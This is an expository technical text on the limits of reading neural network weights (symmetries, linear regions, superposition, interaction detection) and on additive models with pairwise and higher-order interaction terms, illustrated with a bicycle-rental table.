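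This gap can be wide on real data. In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu (2022) trained a fully connected network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units on the Bike Sharing dataset. Its mean squared error was 0.374, hardly better than the 0.387 of a purely additive network. Adding terms for selected pairs of features to an additive network reduced the error to 0.127. The fully connected network could have represented those pairs too, and Enouen and Liu had used a trained fully connected network to select them. Other networks have done better on the same data, so the result reflects one training set-up and not a general limit.

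### Different weights, same predictions

Suppose that training has succeeded and a reader wants to learn from the weights how the model treats working days. Here are two networks with three hidden units each:

- Network A: 300 − 100·ReLU(w) − 200·ReLU(m) + 400·ReLU(w + m − 1)
- Network B: 300 + 100·ReLU(w) − 200·ReLU(w + m) + 400·ReLU(w + m − 1)

Both networks reproduce the bicycle table, and they agree at every other point where w and m are not negative. Yet the unit that receives only w has an outgoing weight of −100 in network A and +100 in network B. Someone who read this weight as the effect of a working day would get opposite answers from two models that make the same predictions. In network B, the second unit subtracts 200 on working days, which brings the total to −100. A reader can only see this by adding up the effects along every route from the feature to the output.

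Two other changes leave any ReLU network's function intact. One is to reorder the units of a hidden layer together with their weights, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A layer of 20 units has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. The other is to multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, 400·ReLU(w + m − 1) is the same as 40·ReLU(10w + 10m − 10). The size of a single weight therefore means little without the weights on the other side of the unit. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives general formulas for both changes. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out, in connection with pruning (removing units or weights a network does not need), that networks with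 different numbers of units can also compute the same function.

Additive models have a similar ambiguity, which centring the curves removes. In a network, one could likewise sort the units and fix the size of their incoming weights, but this would not turn network B into network A. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) use the term hidden symmetry for any freedom in the weights beyond reordering and rescaling, and describe several ways it arises. A unit may be off for every input, so that small changes to its weights have no effect. Or two units in neighbouring layers may never be on together, in which case the weight between them can change without affecting the network's output because, for any input, at least one of them outputs zero.

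How common hidden symmetries are depends on the network's shape. Grigsby and colleagues proved that if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, some settings of the weights have no hidden symmetries, and these settings are not isolated exceptions. In their experiments with random weights, the probability of having none fell towards 0 as networks became deeper and rose towards 1 as the layers and the input became wider together. Earlier researchers had found a way to recover the weights of some networks without hidden symmetries from the function, up to reordering and rescaling. These results concern the function on all possible inputs, but a model's users care only about inputs that can occur. Networks A and B differ at w = −1 and m = 2, where A predicts −100 and B predicts 100, but no day can have those values. On the inputs that can occur, the weights can vary more without changing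 the predictions than these results imply.

### Effects that change from region to region

Picking one version of the weights and tracing every route would still not give a single effect for each feature. In network A, the third unit is off wherever w + m is below 1 and on wherever it is above 1. Working out the formula on each side gives

- below: 300 − 100w − 200m
- above: −100 + 300w + 200m

Each side is an ordinary linear model, with slopes of −100 and −200 below the line and 300 and 200 above it. The interaction consists entirely of the change from one model to the other. Every ReLU network similarly divides the input space into linear regions, in each of which a single linear formula holds. When the input crosses from one region into another, some unit switches on or off.

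A reader can compute the formula for the region around a given case exactly, without a second model. The formula shows how the prediction responds to small changes, but it is less useful for measuring a feature's contribution. For example, a working day at 1 pm lies exactly on the line w + m = 1, so both formulas apply and correctly give 200. In one, the working day contributes −100 to a constant of 300; in the other, it contributes +300 to a constant of −100. Contributions from different regions also start from different constants, so a reader cannot compare them directly.

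In a larger network, the slope for a feature is a sum over the paths from that feature to the output. Each path whose units are all on contributes the product of its weights. The network that Enouen and Liu trained on the bicycle data has 256 × 128 × 64, or about 2.1 million, paths from each feature to the output. Each first-layer weight lies on 8,192 of them, and which of those contribute to the slope depends on the whole input.

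Depth can multiply the number of regions very quickly. Take a single feature z between 0 and 1 and the function

tent(z) = 2·ReLU(z) − 4·ReLU(z − ½)

A pair of hidden units can compute a tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 at z = ½ and falls back to 0 at z = 1. Its output also lies between 0 and 1, so a second pair of units can apply the same function to it. As z goes from 0 to ½, the first tent covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and the second traces a full peak. The second traces another peak as the first comes back down. Two layers therefore give two peaks and four linear pieces, and each further layer doubles the number of pieces. After k layers there are 2ᵏ pieces from 2k units, or 1,024 pieces from 20 units. A network with a single hidden layer needs 1,023 units for that many pieces, because each unit adds at most one bend.

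The weights of the deep version are simple. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the tent as a small stackable module, so the same few numbers recur in every layer. But after ten layers the slope is +1,024 in half of the pieces and −1,024 in the other half, and a change of about 0.001 in z can take the output from 0 to 1. A reader cannot tell from a weight of 2 or −4 whether a small increase in z raises or lowers the prediction at z = 0.3. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar effect in deep networks with several features. A layer maps different parts of its input to the same output, which lets later layers reuse one computation exponentially many times.

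Telgarsky used the tent to prove that a deep network can need far fewer units than a shallower one. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that differs on average by at least 1/64 from every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units. For k = 20, this means that about 24,000 units in about 16,000 layers can compute a function that a million units in 20 layers cannot approximate well. The proof counts how often each function can cross the level ½, which increases much faster with more layers than with more units per layer because each layer multiplies the possible crossings.

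Trained networks have far fewer regions than these maximums. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), the average number of regions along a straight line through a network with random starting weights grows only in proportion to the number of units. Hanin and Rolnick then counted the regions on flat two-dimensional slices through the input space while networks learned to recognise handwritten digits. The count started at about half the square of the number of units, whatever the depth, and changed little during training. It stayed low even when the networks had to memorise random labels, a task where more regions would have helped. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that giving small networks more randomly labelled points to fit could sharply reduce the number of regions they used. They also found that the hardest tasks often left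 the networks without a workable boundary between the classes.

Training also moves the regions. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) used a public breast cancer dataset to count how many times units switched on or off along straight lines between pairs of patients. Training lowered the count between patients with the same diagnosis and raised it between patients with different diagnoses. A reader who knows the formula for a typical case may therefore be able to apply it to similar cases.

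General statements about the network are still impractical to establish, because even a typical network has a huge number of regions when there are many features. Hanin and Rolnick quote the standard formula for one hidden layer with randomly chosen weights. With 60 units, it gives 1,831 regions for two features and about 7.8 × 10¹⁵ for 20. Confirming from the slopes that raising a feature never lowers the prediction would require checking every region that contains possible inputs. Algorithms can skip many of these regions, but the problem is computationally hard in the worst case.

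### Units that take part in several concepts

The features of a bicycle model have names. In a network for images or text, a single input is a pixel or a piece of a word, and what a reader wants to know about, such as whether the picture shows a dog, appears only as a pattern in the hidden units. If each unit stood for one such concept, people could label the units and read the weights between them. Often this is not the case. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describe how single units often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. Researchers call such units polysemantic. (They also call the concepts "features", which is a different use of the word from input variables.)

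A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has units. In a minimal example, one unit stores two concepts. Let p and q be 1 if the respective concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let the unit hold p − q. The next layer reads the first concept as ReLU(p − q) and the second as ReLU(q − p). If at most one concept is present, both readings are correct. If both are present, the unit holds 0 and the network misses both. If the concepts occur independently, each in 1% of inputs, this happens in one of every 10,000 inputs on average, so the unit can store two concepts instead of one with few errors.

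In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied such trade-offs in toy models, small networks that have to pass a list of artificial concepts through a hidden layer with fewer units than concepts and then reconstruct the list. When the concepts were often present, the trained networks kept only as many as they had hidden units and dropped the rest. When the concepts were rare, the networks stored more of them by letting them overlap.

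For instance, five concepts can share two units if they point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The two units' values define a point in a plane, and each concept moves that point by one step in its own direction. To read a concept, the next layer measures how far the point lies along that concept's direction. If only that concept is present, the result is 1. The concepts at the two neighbouring corners give 0.31, and the two further away give −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU therefore leaves a positive number only for the concept that is present. One of the two units takes part in all five concepts and the other in four, so neither has a meaning of its own, although the pair identifies each concept correctly as long as the concepts occur one at a time.

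Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. The evidence for it is that researchers have extracted millions of concepts from layers with far fewer units, that many of these concepts are easier to interpret than single units, and that changing some of them alters the model's behaviour in the expected way. But Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic units do not prove superposition. The extraction methods can find interpretable concepts even where there is no superposition, and a 2024 study found that units can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each concept to have its own. Whatever the cause, a weight between two polysemantic units is hard to read because it links several concepts to several others.

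### What the weights do reveal

Weights still contain some information about interactions. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, proved that two features can interact only if some hidden unit receives input from both, directly or through earlier layers. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. If none of these units depends on both xᵢ and xⱼ, the sum can be split into two functions, one that does not depend on xᵢ and one that does not depend on xⱼ. By definition, the two features then do not interact. The same argument works for three or more features.

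In network A, only the unit with the bias of −1 receives both the kind of day and the hour, so any interaction has to come from there. Most trained networks have no weights that are exactly zero, however, and then every unit receives every feature and the theorem excludes nothing. Tsang and colleagues therefore turned it into a score, which they call neural interaction detection:

1. Train a network with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which pushes unneeded ones towards zero.
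2. For each unit in the first hidden layer, take the absolute weights of the two features and keep the smaller one.
3. Multiply it by the unit's influence on the output. This is the product of the absolute weights along a path from the unit to the output, summed over all such paths.
4. Add up the results for all first-layer units, and rank the pairs of features by the total.

The smaller weight is a sensible choice because a hidden unit that gives one of two features almost no weight can hardly combine them. In support of this choice, Tsang and colleagues approximated a single ReLU of two features by a quadratic formula and found that the coefficient of the product term is proportional to the smaller weight to within 20%. The influence in the third step is an upper bound on how much the output can change per unit change in the hidden unit's value, because it ignores signs and assumes that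 every later unit is on.

Reordering or rescaling the units does not affect the score, but hidden symmetries can. Networks A and B make the same predictions, yet the pair of hour and working day scores 400 in network A, which is the true difference of differences, and 200 + 400 = 600 in network B, because the second unit there also receives both features. Tsang and colleagues give a more extreme case, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), where z is a weighted sum of two features. The expression equals z, so the features do not interact, but both units receive both features and add to the score. They consider such exact cancellation very unlikely in trained networks. The penalty on the weights also helps, since network B needs one more connection than network A.

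In tests on ten formulas with known interactions, neural interaction detection ranked interacting pairs above the others with an average AUC of 0.92. The best competing method, which compares groups of trees with and without an interaction, had an average of 0.87 and was far slower on higher-order interactions. With 1,000 features (almost 500,000 pairs), neural interaction detection reached an AUC of 0.984. On real California house prices, its top pair was longitude and latitude, the combination that an additive model cannot use.

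Some errors arose because a plain network often mixed the separate effects of single features in shared units, which led to false interactions in the scores. Adding a small separate network for each feature fixed this and raised the AUC on one formula from 0.85 to 0.996. Another formula contained the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which a sum of three separate parabolas approximates quite well. There, the small networks absorbed most of a real interaction, and the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.70.

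For higher-order interactions, the method had trouble telling three linked pairs, as in x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, from a single interaction among three features. Correlated features led to both false and missed interactions, as they do with every method of this kind. On a dataset of letter shapes, where the network had to tell the first half of the alphabet from the second, the method found one interaction among all 16 features, which may well be correct but doesn't help the reader understand the network.

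Even a perfect ranking would show only which features act together, not in which direction or by how much, so the three reading questions remain unanswered. Tsang and colleagues used the ranking to build a different model, with one small network per feature and one for each detected interaction. On the Bike Sharing data, this model needed 12 interactions, averaging almost five features each, to match the network that had produced the ranking. Enouen and Liu later found interactions by changing the trained network's inputs and watching its output, instead of using its weights. Their procedure works for any model.

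### What researchers can recover from large networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network computes its output from its weights and the values of its units. Most of this research now concerns transformers, the architecture of current language models. Transformers contain fully connected layers as well as attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. The review by Barez and colleagues describes the field in late 2026.

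One line of work looks for better things to read than single units. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the values of a layer's units in the large model. If h is the list of these values, the autoencoder looks for an approximation

h ≈ Dz

in which z is much longer than h but has few non-zero entries for any one input. Each column of D is a direction in the layer, and ideally it stands for one concept. Training minimises the squared difference between h and Dz plus a penalty on the size of the entries of z. By 2024 the method worked on models with billions of weights. Researchers can also add a direction to the model's internal values, or subtract it, and see whether the behaviour changes. They have used this to make models more or less likely to refuse a request. The fact that one direction controls refusal does not show that it is the only place where the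 model represents it.

Other researchers look for circuits, parts of the network that suffice for one behaviour. Examples include circuits that continue a repeated sequence, compare numbers, or work out who receives something in a sentence. Researchers have also reconstructed how small models trained only on arithmetic do addition. They usually test a circuit by checking whether it preserves the full model's performance on examples of the behaviour.

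This reveals much more than individual weights do, but we still can't read the network directly, as we can a linear model or a GAM. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model with its own errors, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lists the autoencoder's failure to reproduce h exactly as one of the basic limits of explaining a model after training. Experiments that change the network's internal values avoid part of this problem, but their results are too detailed to combine easily into an account of the whole model. Barez and colleagues add that a circuit may be only one of several that produce the same behaviour, and that finding it does not guarantee control over that behaviour. Most current methods explain how a model chose a single token (a word or part of a word) and do not yet extend well to behaviour that unfolds over a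 long answer.

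## Adding interaction terms to an additive model

Instead of searching a trained network for interactions, one can start with a readable additive model and add only the interactions it needs, each as a separate term. A GA2M does this for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum has one curve per feature, as in a GAM, and the second has one surface for each selected pair. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) introduced the name GA2M in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*. They point out that people can still view each surface as a heat map, with a feature on each axis and the contribution as colour. For two features with two values each, the surface is a table of four numbers, so a GA2M can fit the bicycle table exactly.

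Interaction terms are hard to add because there are so many candidates. With d features there are d(d−1)/2 pairs, so 30 features give 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three, 27,405 groups of four and about a billion groups of any size. Even fitting every pair can take too much memory. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, found that additive networks with a term for every pair ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor above about 100 features. At 100 features, a person would also have 4,950 heat maps to read, one for each pair, which is impractical. Most methods therefore select a few terms.

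### Ranking pairs with FAST

The EBM uses a method called FAST, which Lou and colleagues designed to rank all pairs without fitting a surface to any of them:

1. Fit the curves until they stop improving, freeze them, and compute the residuals (outcome minus prediction).
2. Take a pair of features and cut the range of each at one point. The two cuts sort the cases into four quadrants.
3. Predict the mean residual in each quadrant and compute the squared error that remains.
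4. Try all combinations of cuts. The lowest remaining error is the pair's score.
5. Rank the pairs by score and fit surfaces to the residuals for those at the top.

In the bicycle table, the additive fit leaves a residual of +100 or −100 in every cell. Cutting once between the two hours and once between the two kinds of day puts each cell in its own quadrant, which reduces the sum of squared residuals from 40,000 to 0.

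FAST is quick because it keeps running totals of the residuals. Once it has the total for one quadrant, it gets the other three by subtraction and doesn't have to go through the data again for each pair of cuts. In a test on 10,000 artificial cases with 11 truly interacting pairs, FAST ranked ten of them in the top ten. This took about ten seconds, including the time to fit the curves. A more accurate method, which trains a separate model without each interaction, found all 11 but took almost a week.

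The ranking is less reliable when cases are scarce. With 100 features and 1,000 interactions of various orders, FAST needed a million cases to reach an average precision of 0.7 (1 means every true pair ranks above every false one). Correlated features also cause errors. If x₃ is nearly a copy of x₂, an interaction between x₁ and x₂ makes x₁ and x₃ also appear to interact. Lou and colleagues include both pairs in the model and rely on fitting the surfaces to distinguish them. In a test with a correlation of 0.95, the false pair's surface soon shrank during fitting.

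An ordinary decision tree is poorly suited to fitting the surfaces because it chooses one cut at a time, and the curves have already accounted for everything that a cut on a single feature can explain. In the bicycle residuals, both halves average zero whichever feature is cut, so there is no basis for choosing between the features. Lou and colleagues therefore search for three cuts together, one on the first feature and one on the second feature on each side of that cut.

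On ten real datasets, adding surfaces to the model with curves alone reduced its error by an average of 16% for quantities and 19% for yes-or-no outcomes. Random forests, which average many large decision trees, had errors 17% and 21% lower than the model with curves alone. The gain from adding surfaces was largest in recognising letters, where the error rate fell from 17.8% to 8.6%. However, some of these models had up to 1,000 surfaces. On one telecommunications dataset, randomly chosen pairs did almost as well as those chosen by FAST, because 1,000 surfaces covered most of the available pairs. Such a result is better evidence of what pairs can represent than of whether a person can read the model.

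### Selecting terms during or after training

FAST looks at each pair separately and before any surface exists. Ibrahim, Afriat and colleagues (2023), in *GRAND-SLAMIN' Interpretable Additive Modeling with Structural Constraints*, instead choose the terms and fit them in the same training run. They multiply every term by a gate, which is 1 if the model keeps the term and 0 if it drops it:

f(x) = Σ zᵢ·fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ qᵢⱼ·fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

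In the simplest version, each pair has its own gate, so qᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ(Σ zᵢ + α Σ zᵢⱼ), where α is at least 1. Each open gate therefore adds λ to this total for a curve and αλ for a surface.

Gradient-based training cannot adjust a gate that jumps between 0 and 1, so Ibrahim and colleagues let each gate take values in between. They use a smooth function that, unlike the logistic curve, reaches exactly 0 and 1. A further penalty on intermediate values pushes each gate to one end or the other. Once a gate reaches 0, the program stops computing its term, which can make training up to ten times faster. With about 100,000 pairs, they still start with a rough screening, but it keeps about 10,000 candidates, and the gates select from those.

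The gates can also enforce a hierarchy, a rule that a pair may enter the model only if its features have curves of their own. Setting qᵢⱼ = zᵢzⱼzᵢⱼ requires both curves, and qᵢⱼ = (zᵢ + zⱼ − zᵢzⱼ)zᵢⱼ requires at least one. Such rules reduce the number of features users have to measure. *GAMI-Net* (2020), which describes an additive network with a rule of this kind, cites a meta-analysis of published experiments in their support. But the bicycle table is a counterexample, because the best curve for the hour is flat. A method that discards weak curves before it considers pairs would lose the table's only interaction if it required both curves. Joint training can avoid this because keeping the hour's gate open, despite the penalty λ, lets the model use a surface that removes all the error.

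Enouen and Liu's sparse interaction additive networks can include interactions among more than two features, found using a trained fully connected network. The search scores single features, then pairs, then groups of three. It considers a group only if more than half of its subgroups with one feature fewer have passed a threshold, so a pair needs both of its features to pass, and a group of three needs at least two of its three pairs. The score measures the size of effects regardless of their sign, so the hour would pass in the bicycle table, where its effects are large but cancel on average. Each selected group then gets its own small network.

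Enouen and Liu varied the highest order allowed. The table shows the resulting mean squared errors.

| Highest order | Bicycle rentals | California house prices | Release year of songs | Energy use of appliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (curves only) | 0.387 | 0.378 | 0.860 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.302 | 0.842 | 0.763 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.278 | 0.831 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 0.149 | 0.272 | 0.821 | 0.801 |
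| Fully connected network | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

For bicycle rentals, interactions among three or more features do not noticeably improve on pairs. The surface for hour and working day and the curve for temperature together account for 84% of the variance. Predictions of house prices and song years keep improving with higher-order interactions, and the full network predicts song years better still. For appliances, every model with interactions does worse than the curves alone, a sign of overfitting.

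Higher-order interactions are also harder to plot. Enouen and Liu had to draw the joint effect of latitude, longitude and population on house prices as separate maps for low and high populations. Ibrahim and colleagues left three-way interactions out of their experiments because they consider such terms hard to interpret.

### Interactions from a foundation model

On a small dataset, a network trained from scratch may not learn the interactions well enough to reveal them. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use a model that has already learned from other tables. TabPFN-2 is a transformer trained on artificial datasets. Given the rows of a new table with their outcomes, it predicts the outcomes of further rows without additional training. Their method, TabDistill, works as follows:

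1. Give the dataset to TabPFN-2.
2. For each case, hide various sets of features and record how the prediction changes. An algorithm called SPEX approximates the results by a short sum of terms, each for a small group of features.
3. Use this sum to compute the strength of each interaction of up to three features, and list the important ones for that case.
4. Count how often each interaction appears in the lists. Pass the most frequent ones to an EBM, which fits a term for each.

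TabPFN-2 plays no part in the final predictions, so people can read the EBM directly even though an opaque model chose its terms.

Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 datasets with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than 10 features, 35 with a quantity as the outcome and 44 with a class. They compared nine ways of choosing one to eight interactions: FAST, RuleFit (which takes combinations of features from the rules in a random forest) and seven versions of TabDistill that measure interaction strength differently. The table gives average ranks (lower is better) for the main version.

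| Interactions | Quantities (absolute error): TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit | Classes (AUC): TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 6.71 | 2.80 | 4.05 | 4.91 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 4.68 | 5.94 | 3.36 | 3.91 | 4.59 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 4.18 | 5.21 | 3.64 | 3.82 | 4.68 |
| 6 | 3.27 | 4.68 | 5.15 | 4.00 | 3.66 | 4.16 |
| 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 4.71 | 3.59 | 3.77 | 4.00 |

TabDistill's lead is clearest when the model is limited to one or two interactions, which is also when a good choice helps a reader most. As more interactions are allowed, the methods increasingly select the same ones, and FAST is slightly ahead on AUC at five and six interactions.

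Ranks do not show how large the differences in accuracy are, and here they make the differences look larger because seven of the nine methods are closely related. The average ranks for one interaction add up to about 22 instead of 45, so tied methods must all receive the better rank. If all seven related methods choose the same interaction and narrowly beat FAST, FAST drops from first place to eighth. TabDistill's single term can also include three features, while FAST can only choose pairs, so part of the advantage may come from larger terms instead of better selection.

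For example, in a dataset of 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars, TabDistill found an interaction between longitude, latitude and model type, because prices vary with location differently for sport models than for the others. FAST cannot select this term and RuleFit did not find it. Jia and colleagues warn that TabDistill can pass on spurious interactions from the foundation model, and that the second step is often slow on large datasets.

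### One function, many sets of terms

Even if the model contains exactly the right pairs of features, its curves may be misleading, because a surface over two features can also represent anything that a curve over either of them can. Adding any function of a feature to its curve and subtracting the same function from the surface leaves every prediction unchanged. All four rows below describe the bicycle table.

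| Form | Constant | Working day / day off | 8 am / 1 pm | Surface, working day: 8 am / 1 pm | Surface, day off: 8 am / 1 pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured from 1 pm on a day off | 300 | −100 / 0 | −200 / 0 | +400 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Everything in the surface | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 400 / 200 | 100 / 300 |
| Centred, all cells equally common | 250 | +50 / −50 | 0 / 0 | +100 / −100 | −100 / +100 |
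| Centred, five working days in seven | 271 | +29 / −71 | +43 / −43 | +57 / −57 | −143 / +143 |

Someone who looks only at the hour's curve would conclude that, compared with 1 pm, 8 am lowers rentals by 200, has no effect, or raises them by 86, depending on how the model splits the hour's effect between the curve and an interaction surface. Centring is enough to make the curves unique in a GAM without interactions, but it fixes only a curve's height, so the curve's shape can still move into a surface.

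*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, by Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, illustrates the problem with two logical functions that look like different interactions. AND is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR is 1 if at least one is. If all four input combinations are equally common, each function is the sum of a constant, the same two upward slopes, and an interaction term of ±0.25. In AND, this term is positive when the inputs are equal and negative when they differ. In OR, the signs are reversed.

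A standard decomposition called the functional ANOVA divides a model's output between single-feature curves and two-feature surfaces. It requires each surface to average zero along every row and every column, weighted by how common the cases are, and each curve to average zero. The curves then account for as much of the variation as they can, and the surfaces contain only what no sum of curves could express. Exactly one set of terms meets these conditions, as long as the data cover the combinations of features well enough.

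Lengerich and colleagues call the conversion of a fitted model into this form purification. Their algorithm treats each surface as a table:

1. Subtract each row's average from the row and add it to the curve of the feature that labels the rows.
2. Do the same for the columns.
3. Repeat until all averages are zero.
4. Subtract each curve's average and add it to the constant.

In the first form in the table above, the surface's row for working days contains 400 and 0. If all cells are equally common, this row's average of 200 moves to the curve for the kind of day, leaving +200 and −200 in the row. The row for days off contains only zeros, so it stays the same. The columns now average +100 at 8 am and −100 at 1 pm. Moving these averages to the hour's curve changes it from −200 and 0 to −100 at both hours, and leaves +100 or −100 in each cell of the surface. After centring, the hour's curve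 is 0, the curve for the kind of day is +50 and −50, and the constant is 250.

With equal weights, one pass is enough. In general, the amount still to be moved at least halves with each step. For terms with three or more features, the algorithm starts at the highest order and works down. It needs only the fitted tables, so it works on any model made of trees.

Purification can change real models considerably. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the surface for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artefact, which came from the combined influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. In an EBM of deaths in intensive care, the curve for age hardly changed, but the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, changed significantly. The EBM's surfaces had absorbed part of a single-feature effect, even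 though an EBM fits curves before surfaces so that the curves capture as much as possible. *GAMI-Net* addresses the same problem during fitting, with a constraint that keeps each surface distinct from the curves of its two features.

Like the additive fit, the purified terms depend on how common each kind of day is, so the last two rows of the table show different effects for the hour even though their predictions are the same. A purified curve therefore depends on the population as well as the model. A hospital that adopts another hospital's model would get the same prediction for the same patient, but should purify the model again with its own patients before reading the curves. It can also be difficult to estimate how common each combination of features is from limited data. Lengerich and colleagues tried three simple estimates on a model that imitates COMPAS, a system for predicting whether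 defendants will reoffend, and the strength of the effects varied considerably between them.

### What a reader can still answer

Even when the terms are unique, a feature's effect is now spread over several plots. With the settings used in *BAM*, the standard EBM software adds five times as many pairs as there are features. For the 13 features of the Bike Sharing data, it adds 65 surfaces, and each feature appears in ten of them on average.

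With interaction terms added, we can still say exactly what each term contributes to a prediction, but not what each feature contributes. For 8 am on a working day, the centred form (with all combinations of hour and day type equally common) gives 250 for the constant, +50 for the working day, 0 for the hour and +100 for the interaction between the two. These add up to the prediction of 400, but dividing the +100 between the two features requires a convention.

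The second question still has an exact answer. If feature i moves by Δ, the model's sum changes by

fᵢ(xᵢ + Δ) − fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σⱼ [fᵢⱼ(xᵢ + Δ, xⱼ) − fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)]

where j runs over the features that share a surface with i. For a feature with ten surfaces, this takes 22 readings from 11 plots and the values of ten other features. That is tedious for a person but trivial for a computer, and it still shows which partner is responsible for which part of the change.

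General statements are harder to see but still much easier to check than in a neural network. For example, we can check whether raising xᵢ from one value to the next can ever lower the prediction by adding the change in its curve to the worst change in each of its surfaces. Each partner feature appears in only one of these surfaces, so the worst changes can all occur together and the total is the true minimum change in the prediction. (Some of these combinations may be impossible in practice, such as a heatwave in January.) With ten partners of 20 values each, this means checking 200 numbers per step instead of 20¹⁰ combinations. The method doesn't work for terms with three features, because two terms can share a partner but have their worst changes at different values of it. The total is then only a lower bound, which may be too pessimistic.

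### Surfaces with a fixed shape

Being able to plot a surface doesn't guarantee that one can make sense of it. The surfaces of EBMs often have irregular contours and sharp local jumps, which *BAM* considers too complex to compare with expert knowledge. The paper's bivariate additive model goes to the other extreme. It has no separate curves, and each of its surfaces is a single smooth hill or valley:

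f(x₁, x₂) = a·exp(−½[(h₁/s₁)² + (h₂/s₂)²])

Here a is the height, which is negative for a valley. h₁ and h₂ give the position of the case relative to the centre, along two perpendicular axes that may be tilted. The widths s₁ and s₂ determine how quickly the hill falls off, and each can differ between the two sides of the centre. Eight numbers describe this asymmetric Gaussian bump: the height, two coordinates for the centre, one angle and four widths.

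The model also learns which two features each bump uses. At first, each of a bump's two inputs is a weighted average of all features. Training gradually shifts the weight onto a single feature, much as in Kishimoto and colleagues' additive networks, then fixes the chosen features and continues to adjust the bumps. If both inputs end up with the same feature, the bump becomes an ordinary curve. Because the outcome depends on the random starting values, the procedure runs ten times and keeps the model with the lowest training error.

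A model of survival on the Titanic with three bumps shows the advantage. One bump raises the chances of women in first class, another lowers those of older passengers in third class, and the last raises those of women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the constant and the three contributions are −0.010, 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097, which add up to log-odds of about −1.92, or a 13% chance of survival. The bump for age and class accounts for nearly all of the log-odds.

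Such descriptions are possible because a bump's shape is fixed. Its contribution never changes sign, never exceeds its height, and shrinks steadily away from the centre in every direction, so a reader who knows the centre and the widths does not have to look for exceptions elsewhere on the map. However, a pattern with several peaks, such as the morning and evening commutes, needs several bumps, and where they overlap the reader has to add them up again. More bumps generally improved accuracy, and with 15 bumps the model was about as accurate as curve-only GAMs on most of the six datasets.

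Simple shapes do not make the terms unique, however. If the constant is 0, one bump can reproduce the whole bicycle table. It is 400 high, centred at 8 am on a working day, and stretched diagonally towards 1 pm on a day off. But a constant of 300 with narrow bumps of −100, −200 and +100 in three of the cells gives practically the same predictions. The first version looks like one broad pattern and the second like three separate exceptions. Purification would move part of each bump into curves, and what remained would no longer be a bump. *BAM* leaves the question of uniqueness to future work.

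### Leaving the rest to an unrestricted model

Any limit on the number, order or shape of the terms may exclude something that matters. Some designs therefore keep the curves and add one unrestricted model R of all features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + R(x₁, …, x_d)

Adding a term R that can represent any interaction removes the error floor of additive models. It also makes the curves much more ambiguous, because R can represent them too, so for any choice of curves there is an R that gives the same predictions. In the extreme case, all the curves are flat and R accounts for all the variation in the predictions, which leaves the model just as accurate but makes plots of its curves useless for interpreting it.

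The curves therefore depend on how training divides the fit between them and R. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, use splines for the curves and boosted trees for R, train both together, and put a separate penalty on each. A very large penalty on the trees turns the model into a GAM, and a very large one on the curves leaves only the trees. In between, the trees fit whatever they can represent at a lower penalty than the curves, whether or not it is an interaction. Wang and colleagues choose both penalties by predictive accuracy on held-out cases, which does not directly favour the curves.

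The reported π-score is the R-squared of the curves alone divided by that of the whole model, and it shows how much of the fit comes from the curves. For the bicycle table with equally common cells, the score can be at most 0.2, the R-squared of the best additive fit. If R also includes the effect of the working day, the score falls to 0 but the predictions stay the same. A low score can therefore mean that the data contain strong interactions or that R includes effects that a curve could have shown.

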